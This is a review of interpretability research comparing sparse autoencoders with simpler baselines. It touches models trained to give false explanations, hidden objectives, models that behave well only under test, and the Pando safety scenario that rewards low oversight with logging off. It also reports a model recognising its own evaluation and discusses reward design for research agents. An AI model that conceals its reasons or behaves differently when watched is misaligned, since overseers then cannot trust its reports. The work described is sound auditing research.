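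The critic proposes three experiments that come closer to a decisive test. The first is to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, which must rely on something more abstract than particular words. The second is to look for irrelevant latents in a reward model, the model that scores answers during training, and check whether switching them off makes the resulting chatbot less sycophantic. The third is to test whether SHIFT can distinguish a normal model from one that researchers have trained to behave well only while it is being tested. In each case, SHIFT would have to outperform word deletion and linear probes by enough to justify training the autoencoders.

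## On which tasks do interpretability methods beat the baselines?

Interpretability methods do best at exploring a large collection of text when the user doesn't yet know what to look for. In one comparison, a method built on sparse autoencoders produced almost twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the next-best method. Methods that use a model's internals can also improve predictions about models that hide or misstate the reasons for their decisions, but only by a few percentage points, and autoencoders contributed nothing to that gain.

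### Models that give no reasons or false ones

If a model explains its decisions truthfully, an investigator can ask it. An interpretability tool may therefore seem to work when asking would have worked just as well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that controls whether asking works.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about cases described by ten named fields. The three scenarios are buying a car, selecting a film and violating a safety policy. In the safety scenario, the fields include the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each model learned its own randomly drawn decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. A tree might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The team kept only models that followed their assigned tree in more than 95% of validation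 cases.

Some models learned to give only their decisions. Others learned to add the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off", and the rest learned to add a confident but false reason, taken from a rule that shares no fields with the real one. The team trained 20 models for each combination of scenario (3), number of fields (4) and type of explanation (3), for a total of 720.

The investigator is GPT-5.1, which sees ten random cases with the model's decisions and writes down the rule it suspects. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 further cases, and the score is the share of the model's decisions that it predicts correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right. The investigator can also receive the output of one method, computed on the same ten cases:

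- Asking for a reason means starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", and letting it write ten more tokens.
- Gradients measure how strongly a small change to each field would push the model towards yes or no. Relevance patching (RelP) is a more refined way of estimating each field's contribution.
- The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the tokens the model would predict if that layer were its last.
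- The autoencoder method lists the latents that matter most to the decision, judged by their gradients, together with their labels.
- Circuit tracing follows how sparse units similar to latents influence one another from layer to layer.

Zhong and colleagues also included "tree vote", which uses neither a language model nor its internals. It collects decision trees that agree with the ten cases and combines their votes on each new case. The table gives accuracies in percent, with margins of error of about two points.

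| Method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking for a reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree vote | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the models for their reasons worked best on the truthful models. It might have worked better with longer answers, since ten tokens can cut off a reason that mentions several fields. On models that gave no explanation or a false one, RelP beat using the ten cases alone by 4.7 and 3.7 points, respectively. Latents, the logit lens and circuit tracing made no reliable difference.

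Tree vote makes RelP's lead less impressive. On the misleading models it scored 78.5%, about the same as RelP, without any access to internals. It does assume that the rule is a decision tree, which a real investigator would not know. But its score means that the ten cases contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted, so RelP may partly have compensated for GPT-5.1's weak reasoning about those cases.

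Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the investigator gets from the ten cases and the model's explanations. It is measured in nats, a unit like the bit but based on natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or five percentage points, and if the tool provides nothing new, the gain is zero. This limit applies to an investigator who makes perfect use of the evidence, but a real investigator can also gain from a tool that presents the same information more clearly.

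The restriction to ten random cases favours the tools. With only three cases, RelP led by about ten points when the models gave no explanation or a false one, and the gap narrowed as the number of cases grew. Anyone who can compute gradients has the model's weights and can usually query it thousands of times. They can also choose cases that test a specific question. For example, they could check whether a model's decisions depend on logging or oversight by querying it on a case with logging off and oversight high, which a random sample may not contain.

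### Why gradients helped and latents did not

RelP was better at finding the right fields than its accuracy suggests. On models without explanations, the investigator's list of relevant fields had an F1 score of 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% without it. But knowing the fields isn't enough, because a tree that uses four fields has 15 branching points, and the thresholds can differ from branch to branch. On four-field trees, all the methods that used GPT-5.1 scored between 57% and 61%.

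To see why most tools failed, suppose a model decides whether to buy a car based only on its horsepower. The car's description also mentions its colour, so the activations contain that information, and a tool that lists what the activations represent will report it. A gradient measures whether changing the colour would change the decision, so here it would be close to zero.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on the car models. Whether a field belongs to the rule accounted for an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in plain gradient scores, but about 2% or less in the logit lens and autoencoder scores. Which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The autoencoder latents distinguished relevant fields from irrelevant ones no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5, while both gradient methods exceeded 0.79.

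The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and were trained on the original Gemma models, before the team planted any rules. This put them at a disadvantage, because they might not have had a latent for a new rule. Most people who use public autoencoders on a fine-tuned model face the same problem.

Gradients are an old technique, closely related to saliency maps, which Marks gives as an example of an illusory insight. In Pando the true rules are known, so one can check that the gradients do identify the relevant fields. A research agent that searched automatically for a better method found only slight improvements on RelP.

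### Finding a hidden objective

In Pando, the investigator at least knows which ten fields might matter, but an auditor who suspects a model has a hidden objective may have no such list. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue whatever a reward model would rate highly, and teams that did not know this had to discover it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams succeeded by inspecting active latents.

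This was one of the most encouraging results for autoencoders, but semantic search later proved a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, so an auditor who has the training data can look for suspicious material without examining the model's internals. Marks concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, so fewer tasks need interpretability. The baseline requires access to the data, which an outside auditor often lacks.

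Another difficulty is that researchers planted the model's objective. Szablewski and colleagues investigated whether planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. The usual methods train a finished model on examples of the behaviour or documents about it. A more realistic method changes part of the data in the model's original preference training, where it learns which of two answers is better.

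The behaviours were far easier to find in some models than in others, even when they were equally strong. The realistic training method often produced models that were harder to interpret. Copying a behaviour into a different model, by training that model on the first one's outputs, usually made the behaviour much harder still to find. Pando also planted its rules by fine-tuning a finished model, so the methods may do worse on rules that arise naturally than its results suggest.

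Szablewski and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of internal methods. A language model given only ordinary replies on topics unrelated to the planted behaviour could usually infer almost nothing about that behaviour. Two kinds of internal method could sometimes identify it from the same kind of material. One amplified the difference between the activations of the altered and original models, and the other used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. But reading only these replies is a weak baseline, because a real auditor would also ask about many other topics and might come across the relevant ones, such as food or submarines. Autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results.

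### Generating hypotheses about text

Autoencoders have a better record when people use them to study text than when they use them to study a model. Suppose a newspaper has thousands of headlines with click counts and wants to know what makes people click. It could ask a language model, but the model can compare only a limited number of headlines at a time. Statistical methods can use all the data, but the numbers they work with are hard to interpret.

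*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, each a single vector that represents a text's meaning. Regression selects the latents that best predict an outcome, and a language model describes what the texts that activate each latent have in common. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

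The description has to match the latent closely, or the hypothesis may not hold even if the latent predicts clicks well. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the described concept. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, the predictive power of each is the difference in average outcome:

S(Z) = |average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0|

Movva and colleagues prove that

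S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Z = 0], Pr[Ẑ = 0])

Precision and recall measure how well the latent and the concept coincide. Suppose headlines with an active latent have an average outcome of 0.7 and the others average 0.5, so S(Z) = 0.2. The latent and the concept each occur in 10% of headlines. If 95% of the headlines with one also have the other, then δ = 0.05 / 0.9 ≈ 0.06, and the described concept must make a difference of at least 0.14. With an overlap of 80%, δ is about 0.22, which is larger than S(Z), so a difference is no longer guaranteed.

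On headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three rival methods. On artificial tasks with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher. It also cost less than a tenth as much as recent methods based on language models. In two of the real datasets, it found relationships that earlier detailed studies had missed.

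This is a clear win, although the latents describe the texts rather than how a language model works. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) instead uses the activations of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The method runs each document through Llama and records the highest value of each of about 65,000 latents. Llama only processes the documents, so they can come from any source, including other models. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who worked on this paper, had also worked on the Google DeepMind tests in which autoencoders did worse than the baselines.

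Jiang and colleagues use latents to find how a model's answers differ from those of its competitors. They count how often each latent is active in each model's answers and look for the largest differences. Their baseline is a language model that compares pairs of answers and then summarises or groups the differences. The differences found with latents were larger on average when another language model checked them, and finding them cost between a half and an eighth as much. The clearest gains came from comparing one model with many others. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models. When asked how many eggs had left "the basket" in a riddle that mentions only a carton, it pointed out that there was no basket and discussed what the question might mean.

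The compute advantage depends on somebody else having trained the autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues compared the number of tokens that language models processed. That count excludes the training of the autoencoder, which Goodfire had already built.

They also looked for unexpected correlations within a collection. For each pair of latents i and j, they compute the normalised pointwise mutual information:

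NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

The NPMI is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. Keeping only pairs with dissimilar labels removes obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet". Suppose that 4 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and 10 are full of emojis, including all 4 Croatian texts. Then p(i, j) is 0.004, p(i) is 0.004 and p(j) is 0.01, so the NPMI is log(100) / −log(0.004) ≈ 0.83. The score is high even though the pattern appears in only four texts and a language model reading the whole collection could easily overlook it.

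Jiang and colleagues planted correlations, such as Croatian with emojis and baseball rules with slang, in ten artificial texts and mixed these with 990 ordinary ones. The latents recovered the correlations, while a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model, the team also found that mathematics prompts in a special format appeared with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to produce the phrase in response to prompts in that format.

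Interpretability methods have a smaller advantage in topic modelling, which sorts a collection of texts into themes. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) built topic models from latents and found them comparable with existing methods on standard benchmarks, but significantly better on abstract material and short texts.

### Regular expressions and recognised tests

Some successes involve concepts that the user can name from the start. In a separate project from the one on erasing concepts, Karvonen and others used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions in its code, and did better than the baselines. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, for example for anything that looks like an email address.

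Smith and colleagues count this among the few positive applications with a clear comparison, but call most of these settings somewhat niche or contrived. They argue that a regular expression is a fairly simple concept that autoencoders probably capture easily. This limits how far the result generalizes to concepts such as harmful intent. Latents may also suit this kind of task because switching off a latent changes nothing where it is already inactive, whereas an ordinary steering vector is added everywhere and so also affects code unrelated to regular expressions.

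Frontier developers have had success with an even simpler technique. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and at first found none, because the model had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. Claude then seemed not to believe it was in a test, and the researchers could resume measuring its behaviour.

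Nanda does not compare this with another method. The obvious baseline is a prompt telling the model it is talking to a real user, though a model good at spotting tests might not believe it. Such a prompt can also change the behaviour under study. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming tasks showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often. If a model behaves worse after a vector is subtracted, it may have been hiding that behaviour, or the subtraction may have damaged it. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

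Nanda thinks the work is valuable, unlike earlier attempts to understand a model almost completely, which he thinks were useless. But the method that worked here was a plain difference of activations, so the case supports working with a model's internals more than it supports interpretability in Marks's sense.

### Known and unknown concepts

Based on his team's results, Nanda thinks autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when the investigator doesn't know what is happening and needs hypotheses, but do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the investigator already knows which concept to detect or manipulate.

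Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction in terms of inputs and outputs. The concept is an input in detection and steering, where someone specifies it beforehand, and an output in hypothesis generation. The output may still be a familiar concept. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know in advance that it predicts clicks.

Their best argument is that a hypothesis can be checked without the latent that suggested it. Once a researcher has the idea that surprise attracts clicks, a language model or a person can label every headline that mentions surprise, and the researcher can test the idea on those labels. It therefore does little harm if the latent missed some of the headlines, whereas every miss is an error when the latent is used as a detector. The "living room" latent was a poor detector because it missed French text, but it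 could still have suggested a useful hypothesis.

The table compares the pattern with the results so far.

| Task | Does the investigator know the concept? | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a named concept | yes | prompting and fine-tuning beat latents | yes |
| Detecting harmful requests | yes | a linear probe beat latents | yes |
| Explaining clicks, party or ratings | no | latents beat three rival methods | yes |
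| Finding planted correlations in text | no | latents beat a language model | yes |
| Finding a hidden objective | no | latents worked, but semantic search was a good baseline | partly |
| Finding planted behaviours | no | other internal methods sometimes worked, latents hardly | partly |
| Predicting decisions in Pando | the fields, but not the rule | gradients helped a little, latents did not | partly |
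| Preventing regular expressions | yes | latents beat the baselines | no |
| Finding personal data at Rakuten | yes | latents beat other probes but not a fine-tuned model | no |
| Retrieving texts with a described property | yes | latents matched or beat the baselines | no |

In the last task, from Jiang and colleagues, a user describes a property, such as a certain tone, and the system ranks documents by the latents whose labels match the description. The user knows the concept but has no labelled examples of it. Goodfire had a similar problem with its detectors for Rakuten, which had to learn from invented messages and work on real ones. So for some tasks, having good examples to train a probe on may matter more than being able to name the concept. Peng and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders are useless for known concepts, and they mention several positive results.

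Pando suggests a different qualification. The investigator doesn't know the rule, but the prompt already names every field that could matter, so the investigator needs to find out which of them cause the decision. Autoencoder latents are of little use here because they supply a vocabulary of possible concepts, which the investigator already has.

Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's study of how a model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", units for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, so it had apparently planned the rhyme. Experiments that altered the model's internals confirmed this. The researchers discovered something they could not have specified beforehand, but Peng and colleagues' account includes no competing method, so the result can't count as a win over a baseline.

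The evidence that autoencoders help with discovery is weaker than the evidence against using them for detection. Movva and Peng helped write both the paper that introduced the hypothesis method and the one that presents it as a leading example, and Jiang and colleagues built the baselines that their method beat. Language models have also improved since these comparisons and can read more text at once, which removes part of the difficulty that the latents avoided. One commenter on the Google DeepMind results doubts that autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand. The commenter still considers interpretability worth pursuing, because simpler methods that can explain most of a model's behaviour today may not be enough for later models.

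## Do the losses count against sparse autoencoders, the tests, or interpretability as a whole?

When sparse autoencoders lose to a simple baseline, they may work badly, the test may be unfair to them, or the task may not need interpretability. All three explanations are partly true. Autoencoders have serious defects, but repairing one of them barely changed how well their latents classify text. Several of the field's benchmarks are unreliable, but autoencoders lost to prompts and probes on other tests. For steering and for detecting harmful requests, the evidence mostly supports Marks's conclusion that simpler methods already do these jobs, so interpretability has less to add than researchers had hoped.

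### Autoencoders with random parts

If training teaches an autoencoder which concepts a model uses, blocking part of the training should ruin the result. Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped versions to check this:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random vectors that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may turn, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
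- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and its decoder direction.

The table gives scores for BatchTopK, a recent autoencoder design, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 160 latents active per token. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses the one or five most predictive latents, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French, and the score averages success on both.

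| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but that claim relies on the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across two designs and three model layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, the margins are small given that the baseline dictionaries are partly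 random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because among 73,728 latents some will match almost any concept by chance.

Training can still change the directions in the soft-frozen version considerably. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can set u to any direction perpendicular to r. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a concept it has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly along a given concept is around 10⁻³¹⁶, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along the concept. Their stricter limit of 0.95 is a more informative test because it reduces the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31,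 and even then probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

The near-tie on labels, 0.87 against 0.90, also comes from the soft-frozen decoder. A label describes the text that activates a latent. That text depends on the encoder, which was trained without restriction in this version. The frozen encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

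Another problem is that an edit that changes nothing should still get an editing score of about 0.5, because it fails completely on the fact it was meant to change and succeeds completely on the facts it was meant to leave alone. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51–0.53. One frozen version on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485. A close result between trained and frozen autoencoders at these two sites means little, because even the trained ones barely edited anything.

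Korznikov and colleagues present their study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. That is fair, since the study doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing from training. But it does weaken the argument that autoencoders should beat probes because they score well on these measures.

### A repair that left probing unchanged

If autoencoders are at fault, fixing them should improve their results. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found and repaired a large defect. Many language models produce a few extremely large values in their activations, often at the first token. As a result, 70–99.9% of the variation in activations lies along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied.

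An autoencoder that reproduces this one direction gets an excellent reconstruction score even if it reproduces everything else badly. If w is the direction's share of the total variance, then

(unexplained share outside the direction) / (reported unexplained share) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, w is 0.97, so the ratio is about 33. An autoencoder that appears to leave 0.4% of the variance unexplained therefore misses about 13% of the variance outside the direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported variance explained was 99.96%, but the autoencoder missed 33% of the variance outside the direction.

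The large direction also makes important latents harder to find. Researchers often rank latents by how much worse the model's predictions get when a latent is set to zero. Many combinations of latents can rebuild the large direction, so each training run learns a different one, and these latents dominate the top of the ranking. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5–48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19–27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

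The repair subtracts the direction before training the autoencoder and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The labels of the 100 most important latents also improved on five of the eight models tested. On Pythia-1.4B, for example, the AUROC for predicting from a label whether its latent would activate rose from 0.55 to 0.73 when one language model wrote the labels and from 0.67 to 0.74 when another did. Scores fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For randomly chosen latents, scores changed by no more than about 0.03, so most of the improvement came from better latents reaching the top of the ranking.

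The repair improved the labels but not the classification. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents to recognise the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short texts. The repair changed the average accuracy of these probes by less than one percentage point on every model. Probes on the raw activations were still 4–7 points more accurate, and the gap was 1–4 points when the latent probes used 100 latents.

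This is because the large direction held almost no information that these tasks needed. They found that probes on the raw activations were equally accurate with and without it. The repair improved the reconstruction score and the ranking, but a probe that picks latents by how well they predict the label already made little use of the faulty ones.

The repair did help with editing. Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top-ranked latents. On Pythia-1.4B, the repair raised the success rate from 0 to 37.5%. Dropping the faulty latents from the ranking, without retraining, achieved 31.9%. The gains on GPT-2 and Qwen were below ten percentage points. These results agree with Arad and colleagues' finding that the choice of latents can matter as much as the dictionary.

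However, this defect can't explain the best-known losses. AxBench and the harmful-intent test both used Gemma-2 models, which were the least affected of the ten. On Gemma-2-2B, changing the verb succeeded about 64–65% of the time with or without the repair. In Google DeepMind's public autoencoders for Gemma-2, excluding the large direction also barely changes the reported unexplained share.

Even after the repair, only 44–68% of latents across the whole dictionary recurred when Delisle and Tan repeated the training with a different random start. If autoencoders recovered the set of concepts the model uses, two runs on the same data should find mostly the same latents.

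### How reliable are the benchmarks?

David Chanin, who helped build the SAEBench collection of tests, later checked six of its measures in three ways to see whether their scores can be trusted (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026).

He first scored the same autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of these scores, two autoencoders that were each scored once must differ by about

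2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. For SAEBench's probing test with one latent, s is 0.009, so the difference must be at least 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used this test on the same model and layer, and their trained autoencoder led the frozen decoder by 0.029. They averaged over three training runs, which helps, but a single run of the test could not have separated a fully trained dictionary from one with random directions.

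Chanin then scored autoencoders at many points during their training, since a good measure should generally rise as an autoencoder learns. Two of the six measures often fell. One was the quick version of the spurious-correlation test that Karvonen and colleagues derived from SHIFT, and the other was their related class-by-class measure, which switches off the latents for one class. When Chanin compared four autoencoders that differed in one design setting, only seven of 34 scores clearly indicated which design was better. On several of the other scores, each of three training seeds produced a different winner.

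For the last check, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs and compared their scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Probing scores tracked true quality reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 on one set of tasks that combined several features. The spurious-correlation score had a correlation of 0.65 with true quality when the test switched off ten latents. When it switched off 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with ten latents, a "perfect" autoencoder made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The class-by-class score had a correlation of about zero with true quality at its standard setting.

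Chanin recommends abandoning both measures. His results weaken claims that one autoencoder design removes spurious correlations better than another, at least when those claims rely on the quick version of the test. He used only one language model for most of the study, and artificial features may not behave like real ones. But a measure is hard to defend if it ranks a perfect dictionary below trained ones on any data.

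The faulty benchmarks compare autoencoders with each other, so their flaws don't make the comparisons that autoencoders lost to simple baselines unreliable. AxBench scored the text a steered model wrote, and the harmful-intent test scored how well a detector ranked prompts. The most reliable measure in Chanin's study is based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, on which autoencoders brought no overall gain. Bad benchmarks may still have contributed to the losses indirectly. Researchers improve autoencoders through many small changes, and if the scores are mostly noise, they will keep changes that do nothing and discard some that help.

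### Labels for the probe, none for the dictionary

The fairness objection that applies most directly to the lost comparisons is that the two methods start with different information. A linear probe learns from examples labelled with the concept it has to find, such as harmful requests, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary without those labels. For this reason, Smith and colleagues expected the probe to win on familiar prompts and looked for an autoencoder advantage on unfamiliar ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend giving both methods matched information.

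The comparisons partly equalized access to labels. In the harmful-intent test and on the 113 datasets, the probes on latents were trained on the same labels as the competing methods, so only the dictionary was learned without labels. In AxBench, using labelled examples to choose latents closed most of the gap in detection but did not improve steering, so unequal access to labels can explain the loss in detection but not the loss in steering.

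This complaint leaves out that autoencoders have a data advantage too. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. The harmful-intent probe needed about 4,000 labelled prompts. Training an autoencoder is easy to justify if it serves hundreds of purposes, but for a developer who wants a single detector, labelling prompts costs much less.

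A commenter on the Google DeepMind results objects that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful", which agrees with the benchmark's definition of harmful in 98% of cases. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would then be wrong on 2% of the prompts, while a probe could learn the benchmark's definition directly. The latent would score lower than the probe even though it described the model better. This matters to anyone who wants to understand or predict the model, but not to a company that wants to catch harmful requests as its own policy defines them.

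The commenter suggests a fairer test: predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Zhong and colleagues' Pando benchmark is a test of this type, and latents did not help there either. But its autoencoders were not trained on the fine-tuned models, so the objection still hasn't been properly tested.

### Marks's rule

Discussing the Google DeepMind results, Marks says that faults in the autoencoders themselves, such as poor reconstruction, should lower one's opinion of autoencoders only. If an obvious method from outside interpretability beats them, he thinks one should almost always value the whole field less, because the task needed interpretability less than people thought. If another interpretability method beats them, one should think less of autoencoders and more of that method, but one's opinion of the field should barely change.

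Sometimes researchers find a simple baseline only after an autoencoder has apparently succeeded. Marks then lowers his opinion of both autoencoders and interpretability as a whole, and how much he lowers each depends on the baseline. When linear probes also turned out to expose spurious correlations in datasets, he mostly transferred the credit from autoencoders to probes, since a probe used in this way is arguably an interpretability technique.

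The rule is less harsh on the field than it may seem. A better autoencoder might have won, but it could have beaten a strong baseline only by a little. The linear probe for harmful intent had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so a flawless autoencoder could have improved on it by at most 0.001.

### Would a perfect autoencoder have won?

Marks goes further and argues that the harmful-intent experiment tests a broader hypothesis than whether autoencoders work, namely that classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He considers the arguments for that hypothesis fairly weak, and says there was never much reason to expect interpretability to help on this task. He thinks that even if an autoencoder broke every activation down completely into concepts that people understand, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary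 probe. For this reason, he doesn't count the experiment as a test of autoencoders at all.

Nanda replies that anyone who justifies autoencoders by their practical value should expect them to help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if they had done slightly worse than the probe, but the size of the gap worries him. He takes it as a sign that the autoencoders failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or because the autoencoders are bad. His team disagreed about how much weight this one experiment deserves.

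The two positions are closer than they seem. Smith and colleagues, who include Nanda, admit they are now much less sure whether even an optimal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Marks accepts that autoencoders have real faults.

One of the team's measurements partly settles the dispute. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction generally did slightly worse than a probe trained on the original activations. Marks's argument doesn't cover this result because it concerns probes limited to a few latents. His perfect autoencoder would reconstruct every activation exactly, so probes trained on its reconstructions would do just as well. This part of the loss therefore counts against the autoencoders that Google DeepMind used, even if Marks is right about sparse probes.

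The table applies Marks's rule to three of the comparisons.

| Task | What beat or matched the autoencoder | What the rule implies | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | prompting and fine-tuning | the whole field is worth less | better-chosen latents narrow the gap, and one learned edit to activations beat prompting |
| Harmful intent | a linear probe used only as a classifier | the whole field is worth less | if such probes count as interpretability, credit only moves within the field; the reconstruction loss counts against autoencoders |
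| Bias in Bios | deleting gendered words | the success is weaker evidence for autoencoders, and one task fewer needs interpretability | nobody has run the same contest on a cue that is hard to delete |

The entry for harmful intent depends on whether a linear probe counts as interpretability, which is awkward for a rule about evidence. The answer doesn't change what the probe can do, so a developer choosing a detector can ignore the question. It does matter to a funder deciding between interpretability and other research, because studying activations made the probe possible.

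### How much should anyone update?

Nanda changed course because of several disappointing results. He argues that if sparse autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

A made-up example shows how evidence from several losses combines. Suppose an autoencoder would lose a given comparison with probability 0.5 if autoencoders were broadly useful, and with probability 0.9 if they were not. One loss multiplies the odds that they are not broadly useful by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, a modest change. Three independent losses multiply the odds by 1.8³, or about 5.8. The actual losses are not fully independent, because the steering, harmful-intent and 113-dataset studies all relied mainly on Gemma-2 and Google DeepMind's autoencoders for it. A fault in those autoencoders could have affected all three studies.

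How much someone should change their mind also depends on what they expected beforehand. Marks says he had underestimated how many people saw autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs a complete and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He thinks these people have a lot to reconsider. He had treated autoencoders as a kind of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He believes that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the Google DeepMind tests, lowered his opinion of interpretability more broadly. Since the early experiments, he has worked mainly on evaluations and on using model internals, and has done little mechanistic interpretability.

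## Would rewarding task success lead research agents to drop interpretability?

A research agent is an AI system that designs, runs and revises experiments with little human help. If its reward depends only on its score on a downstream task, it has no reason to keep a sparse autoencoder when a prompt or a linear probe scores higher. Whether it would stop looking inside models altogether depends on the task and the permitted methods. In an automated search that Zhong and colleagues ran on their Pando benchmark, the agent kept a gradient-based method and discarded autoencoder latents. But that agent searched for a high score without being trained on the reward, so the result doesn't show how such training would change an agent's behavior.

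### Paying agents for downstream results

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes task success as the reward for agents that invent interpretability methods. It argues that agents can take over this work fairly early because a computer can check predictions about a model's behaviour. Nobody has a comparable measure for more conceptual problems, such as whether an AI system would accept correction. The paper's 66% range for when agents could do open-ended interpretability research is 2027–2030.

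The set-up has two agents. The first, the research agent, writes a method, which is a piece of code. The method runs on the target model before anyone has set a task and produces a reusable description of the model, v. This resembles training an autoencoder once and then using it for many purposes. The second agent never changes. It tries to solve tasks that the research agent has not seen, once with v and once without. For each task, the research agent earns roughly

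reward = (score with v − score without v) + c × (computing power used without v − computing power used with v)

where c sets the value of saved computing power. Producing v also takes computing power, but the formula leaves that out.

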